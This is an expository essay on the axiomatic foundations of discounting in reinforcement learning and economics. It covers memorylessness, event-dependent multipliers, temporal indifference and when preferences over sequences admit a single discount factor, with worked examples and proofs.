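Memorylessness determines how the agent ranks two continuations of the same past, but not how it ranks two sequences with different pasts. Suppose a scenic road to a town has a reward of 2, a motorway to the same town has a reward of 1, and the town has one hotel worth 10 and another worth 9. If the scenic road is so tiring that its multiplier is 0.1, while the motorway's is 1, then the scenic road followed by the better hotel is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, and the motorway followed by the worse hotel is worth 1 + 1 × 9 = 10. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that their axiom leaves comparisons of this kind open.

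### What a multiplier can represent

One possibility is that a multiplier measures how long an event lasts. If an agent discounts time at a constant rate $\rho$, an event of duration $d$ multiplies the value of everything after it by

$$m=e^{-\rho d}.$$

At a rate of 10 per cent a year, $a$ would last about one year and $b$ about seven. This agent discounts time at a single rate, but its events have different multipliers because they take different amounts of time. The multipliers depend on where we draw the boundaries between events. If we split $b$ into two equal halves, each half has a multiplier of about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares this to annual interest rates being larger than monthly ones.

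A multiplier can also be the chance of surviving an event. Suppose the agent doesn't discount at all, but the sequence continues after $e$ only with probability $m$. The expected utility of $e$ followed by $\tau$ is

$$m\,\big(r(e)+u(\tau)\big)+(1-m)\,r(e)=r(e)+m\,u(\tau).$$

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this to eliminate the discount factor. If the world already ends at each step with probability $T$, they raise that probability to $1-\gamma(1-T)$, for example from 0.2 to 0.28 when $\gamma=0.9$. On this interpretation the multiplier describes the world instead of the agent's tastes, so a risk of death already included in the lottery would be counted twice if the multiplier included it too.

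Finally, an event can change how much the agent cares about what follows. A woman might care twice as much about the success of a business after her daughter joins it. The event then has a multiplier of 2, which doubles the importance of later losses as well as later gains. This kind of multiplier can exceed 1, unlike a probability of survival or $e^{-\rho d}$ with positive $\rho$.

An event can take time, carry a risk of death and change the importance of later events all at once. Suppose an event lasts two years, the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and the event makes later ones 1.2 times as important. Its multiplier is about 0.905 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 0.98. The agent's preferences between sequences determine only this product. To separate the factors, we need to know how long the event lasts and have mortality statistics. Whatever these don't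 explain is a matter of taste.

### Earlier routes to the recursion

Economists used event-dependent discount rates long before anyone derived them for sequences of abstract events. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed one in 1968, in a paper that Cambridge University Press later reissued as *Time preference, the consumption function, and optimum asset holdings* (2010). The models of money he was responding to discounted future utility at a constant rate, whatever the person consumed. Uzawa let the rate depend on the person's current utility. If consuming $c$ gives utility at a rate $v(c)$ and the discount rate is $\delta(v(c))$, then over a short time $dt$ consumption adds about $v(c)\,dt$ and multiplies the value of everything later by about $1-\delta(v(c))\,dt$. This is the recursion $r+m\,u$ with a moment of consumption as the event. *An endogenous rate of time preference, the Penrose effect, and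 dynamic optimality* (Uzawa, 1996) extended the theory to capital accumulation and changes in environmental quality.

Uzawa proposed his formula as a model of the consumer. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) later derived the recursion from preferences. Epstein's *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* gave axioms for a class of utility functions over infinite consumption streams that need not be additive over time, and used them to extend earlier results about optimal economic growth. According to Pitis, Meyer and Epstein both obtained his recursion, except that their assumption of bounded utility kept the multiplier at or below 1.

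Patience that varies with consumption doesn't prove that multipliers depend on events. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, points out that models with such multipliers share a number of predictions about choices over time with models of ambiguity aversion, in which people dislike gambles with unknown probabilities. Memorylessness, from which the multipliers are derived, is an assumption about preferences over lotteries with known odds.

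### Ranking plans or ranking sequences

Pitis applies the axioms of expected utility to different objects. A prospect $(s,\Pi)$ is a starting state $s$ together with a policy $\Pi$ that specifies what the agent would do in every situation it might reach. If the agent takes action $x$ in state $s$, let $T(s,x)$ be the resulting lottery over next states. Pitis's main axiom, dynamic consistency, is

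$$(s,x\Pi)\succ(s,x\Omega)\iff (T(s,x),\Pi)\succ(T(s,x),\Omega),$$

where $x\Pi$ means taking action $x$ and then following $\Pi$. The agent ranks policies for the time after $x$ in the same way before it acts and just after it acts, while it still doesn't know where $x$ has led. There are again two utilities for one ranking, and the uniqueness theorem again relates them by a straight line:

$$U(s,x\Pi)=R(s,x)+\Gamma(s,x)\,\mathbb E\,[U(s',\Pi)].$$

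This multiplier depends on the state and the action. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version, it can also depend on the next state, so an operation can have one multiplier if it succeeds and another if there are complications.

Pitis ranks whole policies rather than bare sequences because a sequence doesn't include what else could have happened. Suppose a man drives home drunk and arrives safely. We might judge that sequence by how it turned out or by the risk he took, and the sequence gives us no basis for choosing between the two. A prospect leaves the uncertainty unresolved because it includes everything the policy might lead to.

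Evaluating policies as lotteries over sequences answers much of this objection. Driving home drunk is a policy under which some sequences end in a crash, and expected utility weights each crash by its probability. A safe drive can then have high utility without making the policy a good one. An agent might still mind having taken the risk when nothing went wrong. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can represent this too, because their events include the action, and driving drunk can have a low reward of its own. But if the description of the event omits the odds of a crash, they can't represent an agent whose attitude to the drive depends on those odds.

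Their reasons for ranking sequences are mostly about simplicity. If the states and actions are countable, so are the finite sequences, whereas pairs of states and policies form a large continuous space. They also add only one axiom to expected utility, while Pitis adds two axioms and an assumption that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or the past. The later paper by Shakerinava and colleagues gives the practical reason that people can state preferences between sequences without knowing how the environment works. Two people who disagree about how likely a drunk driver is to crash can still agree about how bad a crash is, but they might rank policies differently.

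Both approaches require comparisons that the agent never faces. Pitis objects that nobody chooses between arbitrary lotteries over complete streams of outcomes. But an agent also never chooses between prospects that begin in different states, because it is always in one state. Pitis asks us to imagine making that choice behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device for choosing principles before knowing one's own position, and concedes that such preferences are hard to elicit.

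### Preferences that break the axiom

The woman who likes variety breaks memorylessness because an Italian dinner reverses her ranking of the two cuisines. Satiation can break it without reversing any ranking of sure things. Suppose someone values a dinner at 10 and a concert at 4. After one dinner, she values a second at only 5 and a concert still at 4, so she prefers a dinner to a concert both before and after. But her choice changes if the alternative to a certain concert is an even chance of a dinner or nothing. Before the first dinner, she takes the gamble, which is worth 5. Afterwards the gamble is worth 2.5, so she takes the concert. No multiplier fits, because the value of dinners has halved and the value of concerts hasn't changed. If eating made her sleepy, so that dinners fell to 5 and concerts to 2, a multiplier of 0.5 would fit, because memorylessness allows an event to reduce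 the value of everything by the same factor.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give a case in which the right second action depends on the first. An agent acts in two states, with the same two actions available in each. The acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. In a version with one step in each state, and the actions left (L) and right (R), the good sequences are (L, R) and (R, L), and the bad ones are (L, L) and (R, R). With a single discount factor,

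$$u(L,R)+u(R,L)=u(L,L)+u(R,R),$$

because each side contains both actions once at each step. If both good sequences have the highest possible utility, the bad ones must have it too. Abel and colleagues call such a task inexpressible, and the trouble is that the value of some policies entails the value of others.

With separate multipliers this equation no longer holds, but the task still violates memorylessness. The agent must prefer R to L after L, and L to R after R. Under memorylessness, both preferences would have to hold in the second state whatever the first action was, which is a contradiction. Bowling and colleagues also trace the failure to their axiom, but they examine only one of the first actions. Preferring R after L causes no contradiction by itself; the contradiction also requires the preference for L after R.

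A negative multiplier would let rewards represent these preferences. Suppose both first actions have a reward of 0, with a multiplier of 1 for L and −1 for R, and that in the second state R has a reward of 1 and L a reward of −1. The good sequences, L then R and R then L, are then worth 1, and the bad ones, L then L and R then R, are worth −1. But an event with a negative multiplier reverses every preference about what follows, which memorylessness rules out.

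Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checking whether some reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. The researchers warn that these trends probably depend on the environments they chose. The tests also used a single discount factor, so separate multipliers might capture some of the tasks that had no suitable reward function. Random sets of policies don't much resemble what a person would want. A more realistic example from the same paper is the instruction to keep moving in one direction on a grid, which no reward that depends only on the agent's current position and action can express.

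### Putting history into the state

The standard reply to all these cases is to add the missing history to the state, as with the woman's last dinner. If the state on the grid includes the agent's last direction as well as its position, the agent can be rewarded for repeating itself. In the left–right task, the agent needs to remember only its first action. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary rewards can't express an ordering of this kind, while a reward machine can. A reward machine has a finite number of internal states, which track what has happened and determine the reward.

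Pitis shows that a suitable state always exists. Two histories belong to the same group if they end in the same state of the environment and the agent ranks all policies the same way after both. Each group becomes one new state, so the agent's ranking depends only on its current state. But there may be uncountably many groups, even if the environment has finitely many states.

The number of states grows with how many past events the agent has to remember. With two kinds of event, remembering the last one creates two versions of each state, and remembering the last ten creates 1,024. Each version may need its own rewards and multipliers, and what the agent learns in one version need not apply to the others. Abel and colleagues give this growth as a reason for studying rewards that don't depend on history.

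Longer memories also make the axiom easier to satisfy. If the state contains the complete history, no two different pasts lead to the same state, and an event such as "Thai after Italian, on the second evening" can follow only one history. Every utility function then satisfies the axiom, with a multiplier of 1 for every event and a reward equal to the change in utility. The axiom therefore rules out utility functions only once we have decided what the state may include.

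The enlarged state also suits Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version of the axiom better than the version with abstract events. They compare only continuations that begin in the same state, so the agent never has to rank "Thai after Italian" as the sequel to a Thai dinner. In the other version, events can follow one another in any order, so the agent must also rank such impossible sequences, and memorylessness applies to them too.

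## Temporal indifference and the single discount factor

Memorylessness gives every event its own multiplier but doesn't require the multipliers to be equal. In the running example, event $a$ has a multiplier of 0.9 and event $b$ has a multiplier of 0.5, and an agent with these multipliers satisfies every axiom so far. Both events preserve the order of continuations, but they shrink the gaps between continuations by different factors. An axiom that picks out agents with one discount factor therefore has to concern the size of those gaps. Bowling and colleagues provided such an axiom, called temporal indifference.

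### Comparing the strength of two preferences

Bowling and colleagues begin by expressing the strength of a preference without mentioning utility. Suppose an agent prefers $p$ to $q$ by as much as it prefers $p'$ to $q'$:

$$u(p)-u(q)=u(p')-u(q').$$

Moving the subtracted terms across gives $u(p)+u(q')=u(q)+u(p')$. If we halve both sides, each becomes the expected utility of a fair coin flip, so the agent is indifferent between two lotteries:

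$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12 q'\ \sim\ \tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 p'.$$

If $p$, $q$, $p'$ and $q'$ have utilities of 7, 4, 5 and 2, both lotteries have an expected utility of 4.5. Someone who doesn't know these numbers can still find out whether the two preferences are equally strong by offering the agent a choice between the lotteries.

The same method works when one preference is stronger than the other. Suppose that, once an event $e$ comes first, the agent prefers $p$ to $q$ by $\gamma$ times as much as it did before:

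$$u(e\cdot p)-u(e\cdot q)=\gamma\,\big(u(p)-u(q)\big).$$

Rearranging gives $u(e\cdot p)+\gamma u(q)=u(e\cdot q)+\gamma u(p)$. The coefficients 1 and $\gamma$ add up to $1+\gamma$, so dividing by $1+\gamma$ turns them into probabilities. The result is temporal indifference:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot p)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,q\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot q)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,p.$$

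In both lotteries, a weighted coin determines whether the agent gets $e$ followed by a continuation, or a continuation straight away. One lottery puts $p$ after $e$ and $q$ on its own, and the other swaps them. If $p$ is better, moving it from the side with $e$ to the side without $e$ gains $u(p)-u(q)$ on the side without $e$ and loses $\gamma$ times as much on the side with $e$. To offset this difference when $\gamma$ is below 1, the coin is weighted toward the side with $e$. The probabilities of the sides with and without $e$ are 2/3 and 1/3 for $\gamma=0.5$, and 10/19 and 9/19, or about 0.53 and 0.47, for $\gamma=0.9$.

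With $\gamma=1$ the coin is fair, and the agent is indifferent to which continuation $e$ delays. Bowling and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent likes one continuation far more than the other. With $\gamma=0$ the coin always lands on the side with $e$, and the axiom reduces to $e\cdot p\sim e\cdot q$, so $e$ is terminal.

### One parameter per event, or one for all events

Bowling and colleagues allow the parameter to depend on the event. Shakerinava and colleagues use one parameter for all events. The two axioms contain the same formula, but "there is a number" comes in a different place:

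- Separate parameters: for every event $e$ there is a number $\gamma(e)$ such that the indifference holds for all $p$ and $q$.
- Common parameter: there is a number $\gamma$ such that the indifference holds for all $e$, $p$ and $q$.

With separate parameters, temporal indifference adds almost nothing to memorylessness. A memoryless agent has $u(e\cdot p)=r(e)+m(e)u(p)$, and therefore

$$u(e\cdot p)-u(e\cdot q)=m(e)\,\big(u(p)-u(q)\big),$$

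which is temporal indifference with $\gamma(e)=m(e)$. Conversely, if this equation holds with a positive $\gamma(e)$ in place of $m(e)$, its two sides have the same sign, so the agent prefers $e\cdot p$ to $e\cdot q$ exactly when it prefers $p$ to $q$.

Bowling and colleagues state this equivalence as a theorem. Their main axiom restricts $\gamma(e)$ to numbers from 0 to 1, but they drop the upper limit for the theorem because someone can be memoryless and have a larger multiplier. For example, the woman who cares twice as much about a business after her daughter joins it is memoryless, and her multiplier is 2. The equivalence also needs the exception for terminal events, because an event with $\gamma(e)=0$ is terminal.

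### The single-factor theorem

The common parameter has a much stronger consequence. An agent that satisfies the four axioms of expected utility also satisfies temporal indifference with a common $\gamma$ if and only if, for every event $e$ and every sequence $\tau$,

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\gamma\,u(\tau).$$

Shakerinava and colleagues prove a version of this that also covers agents who violate continuity. For agents whose utility is a single number, the proof goes as follows.

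Suppose the agent satisfies temporal indifference. Let $p$ be the sequence $\tau$ and let $q$ be the empty sequence $\varepsilon$, which has utility 0. The two lotteries have equal expected utility, so

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}\,u(e\cdot\tau)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot 0=\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}\,r(e)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,u(\tau).$$

Multiplying by $1+\gamma$ gives the formula. Applying it to each event of a sequence in turn produces the discounted sum:

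$$u(e_1,\dots,e_n)=r(e_1)+\gamma\,u(e_2,\dots,e_n)=\dots=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-1}r(e_i).$$

For the converse, suppose the formula holds and take any two sequences $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. Then

$$u(e\cdot\tau_1)+\gamma\,u(\tau_2)=r(e)+\gamma\,u(\tau_1)+\gamma\,u(\tau_2).$$

The right side stays the same if $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ trade places, so the left side does too. Dividing by $1+\gamma$ gives the two lotteries in the axiom, and averaging over sequences extends the result to lotteries $p$ and $q$. (The published proof of this half has $\tau_1$ in several places where it needs $\tau_2$, but the argument is sound once we correct this.)

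The theorem does not assume memorylessness, which follows from the formula whenever $\gamma$ is positive. The proof uses only cases in which one of the continuations is nothing, and an agent that passes the test in all those cases also passes it for every other pair of continuations. Only one $\gamma$ fits, unless the agent is indifferent between all sequences.

### Testing the two events

In the running example, $a$ has a reward of 2 and $b$ a reward of 1. Put $b$ first and let the two continuations be $a$ and nothing. The agent then compares a chance of $(b,a)$, and otherwise nothing, with a chance of $b$ alone, and otherwise $a$ alone. At $\gamma=0.5$ the first lottery is worth

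$$\tfrac23\times 2+\tfrac13\times 0\approx1.33,$$

and the second is worth

$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times 2\approx1.33.$$

The table also shows what happens at $\gamma=0.9$, and when $a$ comes first with $b$ as the continuation.

| First event | Continuation | $\gamma$ | Both together, or nothing | One or the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | $a$ | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| $b$ | $a$ | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.47 |
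| $a$ | $b$ | 0.5 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| $a$ | $b$ | 0.9 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Event $b$ passes only at $\gamma=0.5$ and event $a$ only at $\gamma=0.9$. The agent therefore satisfies temporal indifference if each event has its own parameter, but violates it if both share one. At $\gamma=0.9$, the agent would rather have $a$ alone than after $b$, because the odds compensate for losing only a tenth of the value of $a$, whereas $b$ takes away half.

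### A test that does not mention $\gamma$

To check temporal indifference with a common parameter, we need to know the parameter or try every possible value. If the agent is memoryless, a simpler test is available. All its multipliers are equal exactly when, for all events $e$ and $e'$ and every continuation $\tau$,

$$\tfrac12(e\cdot\tau)+\tfrac12 e'\ \sim\ \tfrac12(e'\cdot\tau)+\tfrac12 e.$$

This test is an original derivation, not a result from the papers on temporal indifference, though two published results come close to it. To prove it, multiply both expected utilities by 2 and use the recursion for a memoryless agent. The left lottery gives $r(e)+m(e)u(\tau)+r(e')$ and the right one gives $r(e')+m(e')u(\tau)+r(e)$. The rewards cancel, leaving a difference of

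$$\big(m(e)-m(e')\big)\,u(\tau).$$

If the multipliers are equal, this is always 0. If they differ, it is nonzero for any continuation that the agent doesn't regard as equal to nothing. One such continuation is therefore enough to compare two events. (An agent that is indifferent between all sequences passes the test trivially, and any multipliers fit it.)

In the running example, let $e=a$, $e'=b$ and $\tau=(a)$. An even chance of $(a,a)$ or $b$ is worth $\tfrac12(3.8+1)=2.4$, while an even chance of $(b,a)$ or $a$ is worth $\tfrac12(2+2)=2.0$. The agent prefers the first, so its multipliers are unequal.

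Both lotteries give the agent the same chance of $a$ in first place, of $b$ in first place, and of $a$ in second place. They differ only in which first event is followed by $a$. An agent with a single discount factor cares about the probability of each event in each position, but not about which events occur together.

Bowling and colleagues prove the same indifference for agents with $\gamma=1$, as a step towards another theorem. Their method is to subtract one instance of temporal indifference from another, and this works for any $\gamma$ that the two events share. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a similar axiom, credited to Richard Meyer's work of 1976, in which whole histories take the place of $e$ and $e'$:

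$$\tfrac12(h\cdot\tau)+\tfrac12(h'\cdot\tau')\ \sim\ \tfrac12(h\cdot\tau')+\tfrac12(h'\cdot\tau).$$

If $h$ and $h'$ contain the same number of events, any agent with a single discount factor satisfies temporal indifference. If their lengths can differ, the same continuation can arrive sooner after one than after the other, and an agent that is always indifferent to this difference in timing must have $\gamma=1$.

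The test can't replace memorylessness. By itself it requires only that $u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+g(\tau)$ for some function $g$, which need not be a multiple of $u$. Suppose a woman prefers Italian food on the first evening and Thai food on the second, regardless of what she eats on the other evening. She passes the test for two-evening sequences, because her two dinners don't interact. But she isn't memoryless, because her preference between Italian and Thai reverses when another dinner comes first.

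### Additivity

An agent with $\gamma=1$ adds up rewards without discounting them. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh characterise this agent with an axiom called additivity. For any histories $h$ and $h'$, any lotteries $p$, $q$, $x$ and $y$, and any probability $\alpha$,

$$\alpha(h\cdot p)+(1-\alpha)x\succsim\alpha(h\cdot q)+(1-\alpha)y$$

$$\iff\ \alpha(h'\cdot p)+(1-\alpha)x\succsim\alpha(h'\cdot q)+(1-\alpha)y.$$

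The agent chooses between two coin flips. One gives the history $h$ followed by $p$ on heads and $x$ on tails, and the other gives $h$ followed by $q$ on heads and $y$ on tails. The agent may have to accept something worse on tails to get something better on heads. Additivity requires that replacing $h$ with $h'$ in both flips never change the choice.

Memorylessness is the special case of temporal indifference in which $h'$ is empty and the tails side is the same in both lotteries. Independence then lets us drop the tails side, so the agent only needs to know which continuation is better. When the tails sides differ, the agent also has to weigh how much better it is. In the running example, event $b$ satisfies memorylessness but violates temporal indifference. Suppose a fair coin offers either $a$ on heads and nothing on tails, or nothing on heads and $(b,b)$ on tails. The utility of $a$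 is 2 and that of $(b,b)$ is 1.5, so the first option is worth 1 and the second 0.75, and the agent takes the first. Now put $b$ before the heads outcome in both options. The first is still worth 1, because $(b,a)$ has a utility of 2, but the second is now worth $\tfrac12(1+1.5)=1.25$, so the agent switches.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use one such comparison to prove that the multiplier must be 1. An agent is always indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with its two halves listed in the opposite order:

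$$\tfrac12\tau+\tfrac12\varepsilon\ \sim\ \tfrac12\varepsilon+\tfrac12\tau.$$

By additivity, it stays indifferent when $e$ comes before the first half on each side:

$$\tfrac12(e\cdot\tau)+\tfrac12\varepsilon\ \sim\ \tfrac12 e+\tfrac12\tau.$$

In terms of utility, this means $r(e)+m(e)u(\tau)=r(e)+u(\tau)$, so $m(e)=1$ whenever $u(\tau)$ is not 0. The second indifference is also temporal indifference with $\gamma=1$, and Bowling and colleagues prove that the two axioms are equivalent in that case.

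Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh find additivity hard to interpret, and suggest checking a consequence of it instead. If one opening is better than another and one ending is better than another, then the better opening followed by the better ending must be the best combination. This can fail with separate multipliers, as in the example of the scenic road and the motorway. With a single factor below 1, it holds if the two openings contain the same number of events, but can fail otherwise. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$, a two-event opening is worth 1.1, a one-event opening is worth 1, and the possible endings are worth 10 and 9. The better opening and ending together are worth $1.1+0.25\times10=3.6$, while the worse opening and ending are worth $1+0.5\times9=5.5$.

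### Koopmans's postulates and undiscounted rewards

Economists had already derived a single discount factor from preferences over streams of consumption, without using lotteries. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) considered an agent that ranks infinite streams of consumption. His postulates include continuity and the requirement that consumption in the first period can make a difference to the ranking. They also include stationarity, the counterpart of memorylessness, under which two streams with the same first period keep their order when we remove that period and move the rest one period earlier.

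Koopmans combined stationarity with the requirements that the ranking of first-period consumption not depend on what follows, and that the ranking of what follows not depend on first-period consumption. The result is a recursion,

$$U(c_1,c_2,c_3,\dots)=V\big(v(c_1),\,U(c_2,c_3,\dots)\big),$$

where $v$ measures the value of consumption in one period and $V$ increases in both of its arguments. $V$ need not be a sum, so the weight on the future can still vary with consumption. To get a constant factor, Koopmans needed a further independence postulate. The agent's ranking of consumption in the first two periods together must not depend on what happens later. With this postulate, he could represent the ranking of programmes by a discounted sum with one factor for all periods.

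The requirement about first-period consumption already excludes some agents with separate multipliers. In the running example, the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ when nothing follows. If a disaster with a utility of −3 follows, $a$ gives a total of $2+0.9\times(-3)=-0.7$ and $b$ gives $1+0.5\times(-3)=-0.5$, so the agent prefers $b$, because the smaller multiplier gives the disaster less weight. With a single factor, the same amount $\gamma u(\tau)$ is added whichever event comes first, so the preference cannot reverse.

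Koopmans also wanted to explain impatience because, according to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, calling it a mere preference doesn't explain why it is so general. He showed that his postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bowling and colleagues instead assume it in their axiom by restricting $\gamma(e)$ to at most 1. On finite sequences, an agent with $\gamma=1.1$ meets every other condition. It values three events with a reward of 10 each at $10+11+12.1=33.1$.

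Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, gives axioms for agents that don't discount. He takes infinite streams of numerical rewards as given instead of deriving the rewards from preferences. One axiom is Koopmans's stationarity. Another makes the agent indifferent to swapping two rewards in a stream, so a reward counts the same at any date. If the rewards stand for the welfare of successive generations, this axiom treats the generations equally. A third requires the ranking of two streams to stay the same when we add the same stream to both.

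For an agent with a single factor, indifference to such a swap is enough to force $\gamma=1$. Exchanging two neighbouring events at the start of a sequence changes its utility by $(1-\gamma)(r(e)-r(e'))$, which is 0 for events with different rewards only if $\gamma=1$. But with separate multipliers, an agent can be indifferent to the order of events and still have no single factor. Take an investor who starts with one unit of wealth and cares only about her expected final wealth. An event that multiplies her wealth by $k$ has a reward of $k-1$ and a multiplier of $k$:

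$$u(e\cdot\tau)=k\,(1+u(\tau))-1=(k-1)+k\,u(\tau).$$

She is indifferent between doubling then tripling her wealth and tripling then doubling it. Her ranking of riskless sequences fits an undiscounted sum in which multiplying her wealth by $k$ has value $\log k$. But her multipliers are 2 for doubling and 3 for tripling, and she fails the half–half test because an even chance of either tripling then doubling or doubling once is worth $\tfrac12(5+1)=3$, while an even chance of either doubling twice or tripling once is worth $\tfrac12(3+2)=2.5$. A constant discount factor can therefore fit choices without risk even when it doesn't fit choices between lotteries.

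Jonsson's axioms exclude the investor's preferences if we use $k-1$ as the reward. Exchanging two rewards leaves a stream equally good, so (1, 0), followed by zeros, is as good as (0, 1). Adding a reward of 1 to the first period of both streams keeps them equally good, so (2, 0) must be as good as (1, 1). But (2, 0) triples the investor's wealth once, which is worth 2 to her, while (1, 1) doubles it twice, which is worth 3.

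### A demand of rationality or a modelling choice

The theorems show which preferences fit a single discount factor, but not that anyone ought to have them. An agent with unequal multipliers satisfies the four axioms and carries out its plans, so the arguments from time consistency don't apply to it. A defender of the single factor needs another reason why the agent should pass the half–half test.

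Both lotteries give the same chances of the same events in the same positions. Concluding from this that the agent has no reason to prefer either one assumes that it doesn't matter which events occur together, which is the point in dispute. The usual defence of independence doesn't support that assumption, because it concerns outcomes that never both occur. In the sequence $(b,a)$, the agent gets both events, and $b$ can affect how much $a$ is worth to it.

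Pitis rejects a fixed factor as a general requirement. Every agent that maximises a discounted sum of bounded rewards with a fixed $\gamma<1$ satisfies his seven axioms of rational planning, but other agents satisfy them too. In his example, someone must walk along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. With a state for each path and $\gamma=0.9$, the utilities of these routes and the high path determine the rewards. Those rewards imply that the low path is worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the walker's preference between them. Pitis proves that no other fixed factor from 0 up to 1 works either, although the utilities violate none of his axioms.

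The example shows that a fixed factor doesn't follow from Pitis's axioms. A stricter theorist could reply that the axioms are too weak and that the walker's utilities are a reason to add another. Pitis answers that the utilities don't look irrational, and he offers his framework as a minimal account of rational planning. The theorist would then have to explain what goes wrong for the walker, which the theorems about temporal indifference don't do.

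Even standard practice in reinforcement learning departs from a strict single factor for tasks that end, since the factor is usually a positive constant until the end and 0 from then on. Bowling and colleagues accept Pitis's criticism for these tasks. If one event is terminal and the agent isn't indifferent between all sequences, a common factor would have to be 0 for every event, and the agent would care only about the first event. A modeller can avoid this by adding a final state in which every later event has a reward of 0, so that the final event can keep the common factor.

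Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat additivity as a condition to check for a particular task. They warn that researchers who infer rewards from an agent's behaviour may get poor results unless the agent's preferences satisfy it. It seems right to treat temporal indifference the same way. It describes agents for whom an event's weight changes only with its position, and whether an agent fits that description depends partly on how the modeller has divided the world into events.

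### Events of unequal length

Suppose a woman discounts time at a constant rate of 10 per cent a year and can accept either a one-year posting or a seven-year posting. Her multipliers are about 0.905 for the short posting and 0.497 for the long one. In the half–half test, she chooses whether a possible prize worth 10 would follow the short posting or the long one. She prefers it to follow the short posting, by $\tfrac12(0.905-0.497)\times10\approx2.0$, because it then comes six years sooner. She is an ordinary exponential discounter, but a common parameter for the two postings would require her to ignore those six years.

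The obvious repair is to divide the long posting into seven one-year events, each with a multiplier of 0.905. Their product is 0.497, so the prize keeps its weight, and every event now has the same multiplier. But the reward has to be divided too. If the whole posting has a reward of 5, seven equal yearly rewards of about 0.95 have the same discounted total. The first three years would then be worth about 2.6. That may be reasonable for a job with a yearly salary, but not for seven years of medical training that are worthless unless she finishes. Then the reward of the seventh year depends on whether she completed the other six, so the state has to record her progress.

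Events of very different lengths need small units. Dividing the seven years into days would produce more than 2,500 events, each with a multiplier of about 0.9997. Small errors in a factor so close to 1 have large effects over long periods. Pitis notes that raising $\gamma$ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward that continues forever by more than 10 per cent. Keeping the postings whole and giving each its own multiplier avoids both the extra events and the need to value unfinished ones.

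Dividing time into equal periods doesn't give a single discount factor when events of the same length have different multipliers. If a dangerous year has a lower multiplier than a quiet one because the agent may die, the modeller can put the risk of death into the lottery instead. If an event changes how much the agent cares about what follows, the modeller can put that change into the rewards. For the woman whose daughter joins her business, the modeller needs only two versions of each later event, one where the daughter has not joined and one where she has, with twice the reward in the second.

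The number of versions can also grow without limit. Suppose we want the agent in the running example to have a single factor of 0.9. Each earlier $b$ multiplies later rewards by 0.5 instead of 0.9, so we have to multiply those rewards by 5/9 for every earlier $b$. Event $a$ then has a reward of 2 if there was no earlier $b$, about 1.11 after one and about 0.62 after two. The sequence $(b,a)$ still has a utility of $1+0.9\times1.11\approx2$, but the state has to include the number of earlier $b$s.

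## Which choices reveal the multipliers

If an agent is memoryless, a few choices between lotteries are enough to measure its multipliers and find out whether they are equal. But some of those choices may be between sequences that start in different states, and an agent that is already in one state never faces such a choice.

### Break-even odds

We can measure the utility of a sequence by its break-even odds against the best and worst sequences, just as for Rome between Paris and the village. In the running example, with $(a,a)$ as the best sequence and nothing as the worst, these are:

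| Sequence | Break-even probability of $(a,a)$ |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| $(b)$ | 0.263 |
| $(b,b)$ | 0.395 |
| $(a)$ | 0.526 |
| $(a,a)$ | 1 |

These probabilities are utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rewards of $b$ and $a$ on this scale are 0.263 and 0.526. If the worst sequence were worse than nothing, we would subtract the figure for nothing from all the others. The multipliers come from rearranging $u(e\cdot h)=r(e)+m(e)u(h)$:

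$$m(e)=\frac{u(e\cdot h)-u(e)}{u(h)}.$$

Any continuation $h$ will do if its utility isn't 0. With $h=e$ the formula becomes

$$m(e)=\frac{u(e,e)}{u(e)}-1,$$

which gives $1/0.526-1\approx0.9$ for $a$ and $0.395/0.263-1\approx0.5$ for $b$. This shortcut fails for an event with a reward of 0, such as the quiet year in the earlier example, because two quiet years are worth as little as one. We then need a different continuation, such as a payment after the quiet year.

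Bowling and colleagues turn the shortcut into an algorithm. It lists the empty sequence, every event on its own and every event twice in a row, then sorts these sequences by the agent's preferences. It then searches for the break-even odds of each sequence, stopping when two successive estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Finally, it sets the utility of the empty sequence to 0 and computes a reward and a multiplier for each event.

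For $n$ kinds of event, the stated running time is $O(2n\log n)$, mostly for sorting. This does not account for the number of questions needed to reach a given precision. Halving an interval until it is shorter than 0.001 takes about ten questions per sequence, so 100 kinds of event require about 2,000 questions about odds, besides the sorting. As printed, the search also starts with a probability of 1 on the worst sequence and, if the agent prefers the sequence being tested, raises it to 1.5, which is not a valid probability. Ordinary bisection, which always tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, fixes this error and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

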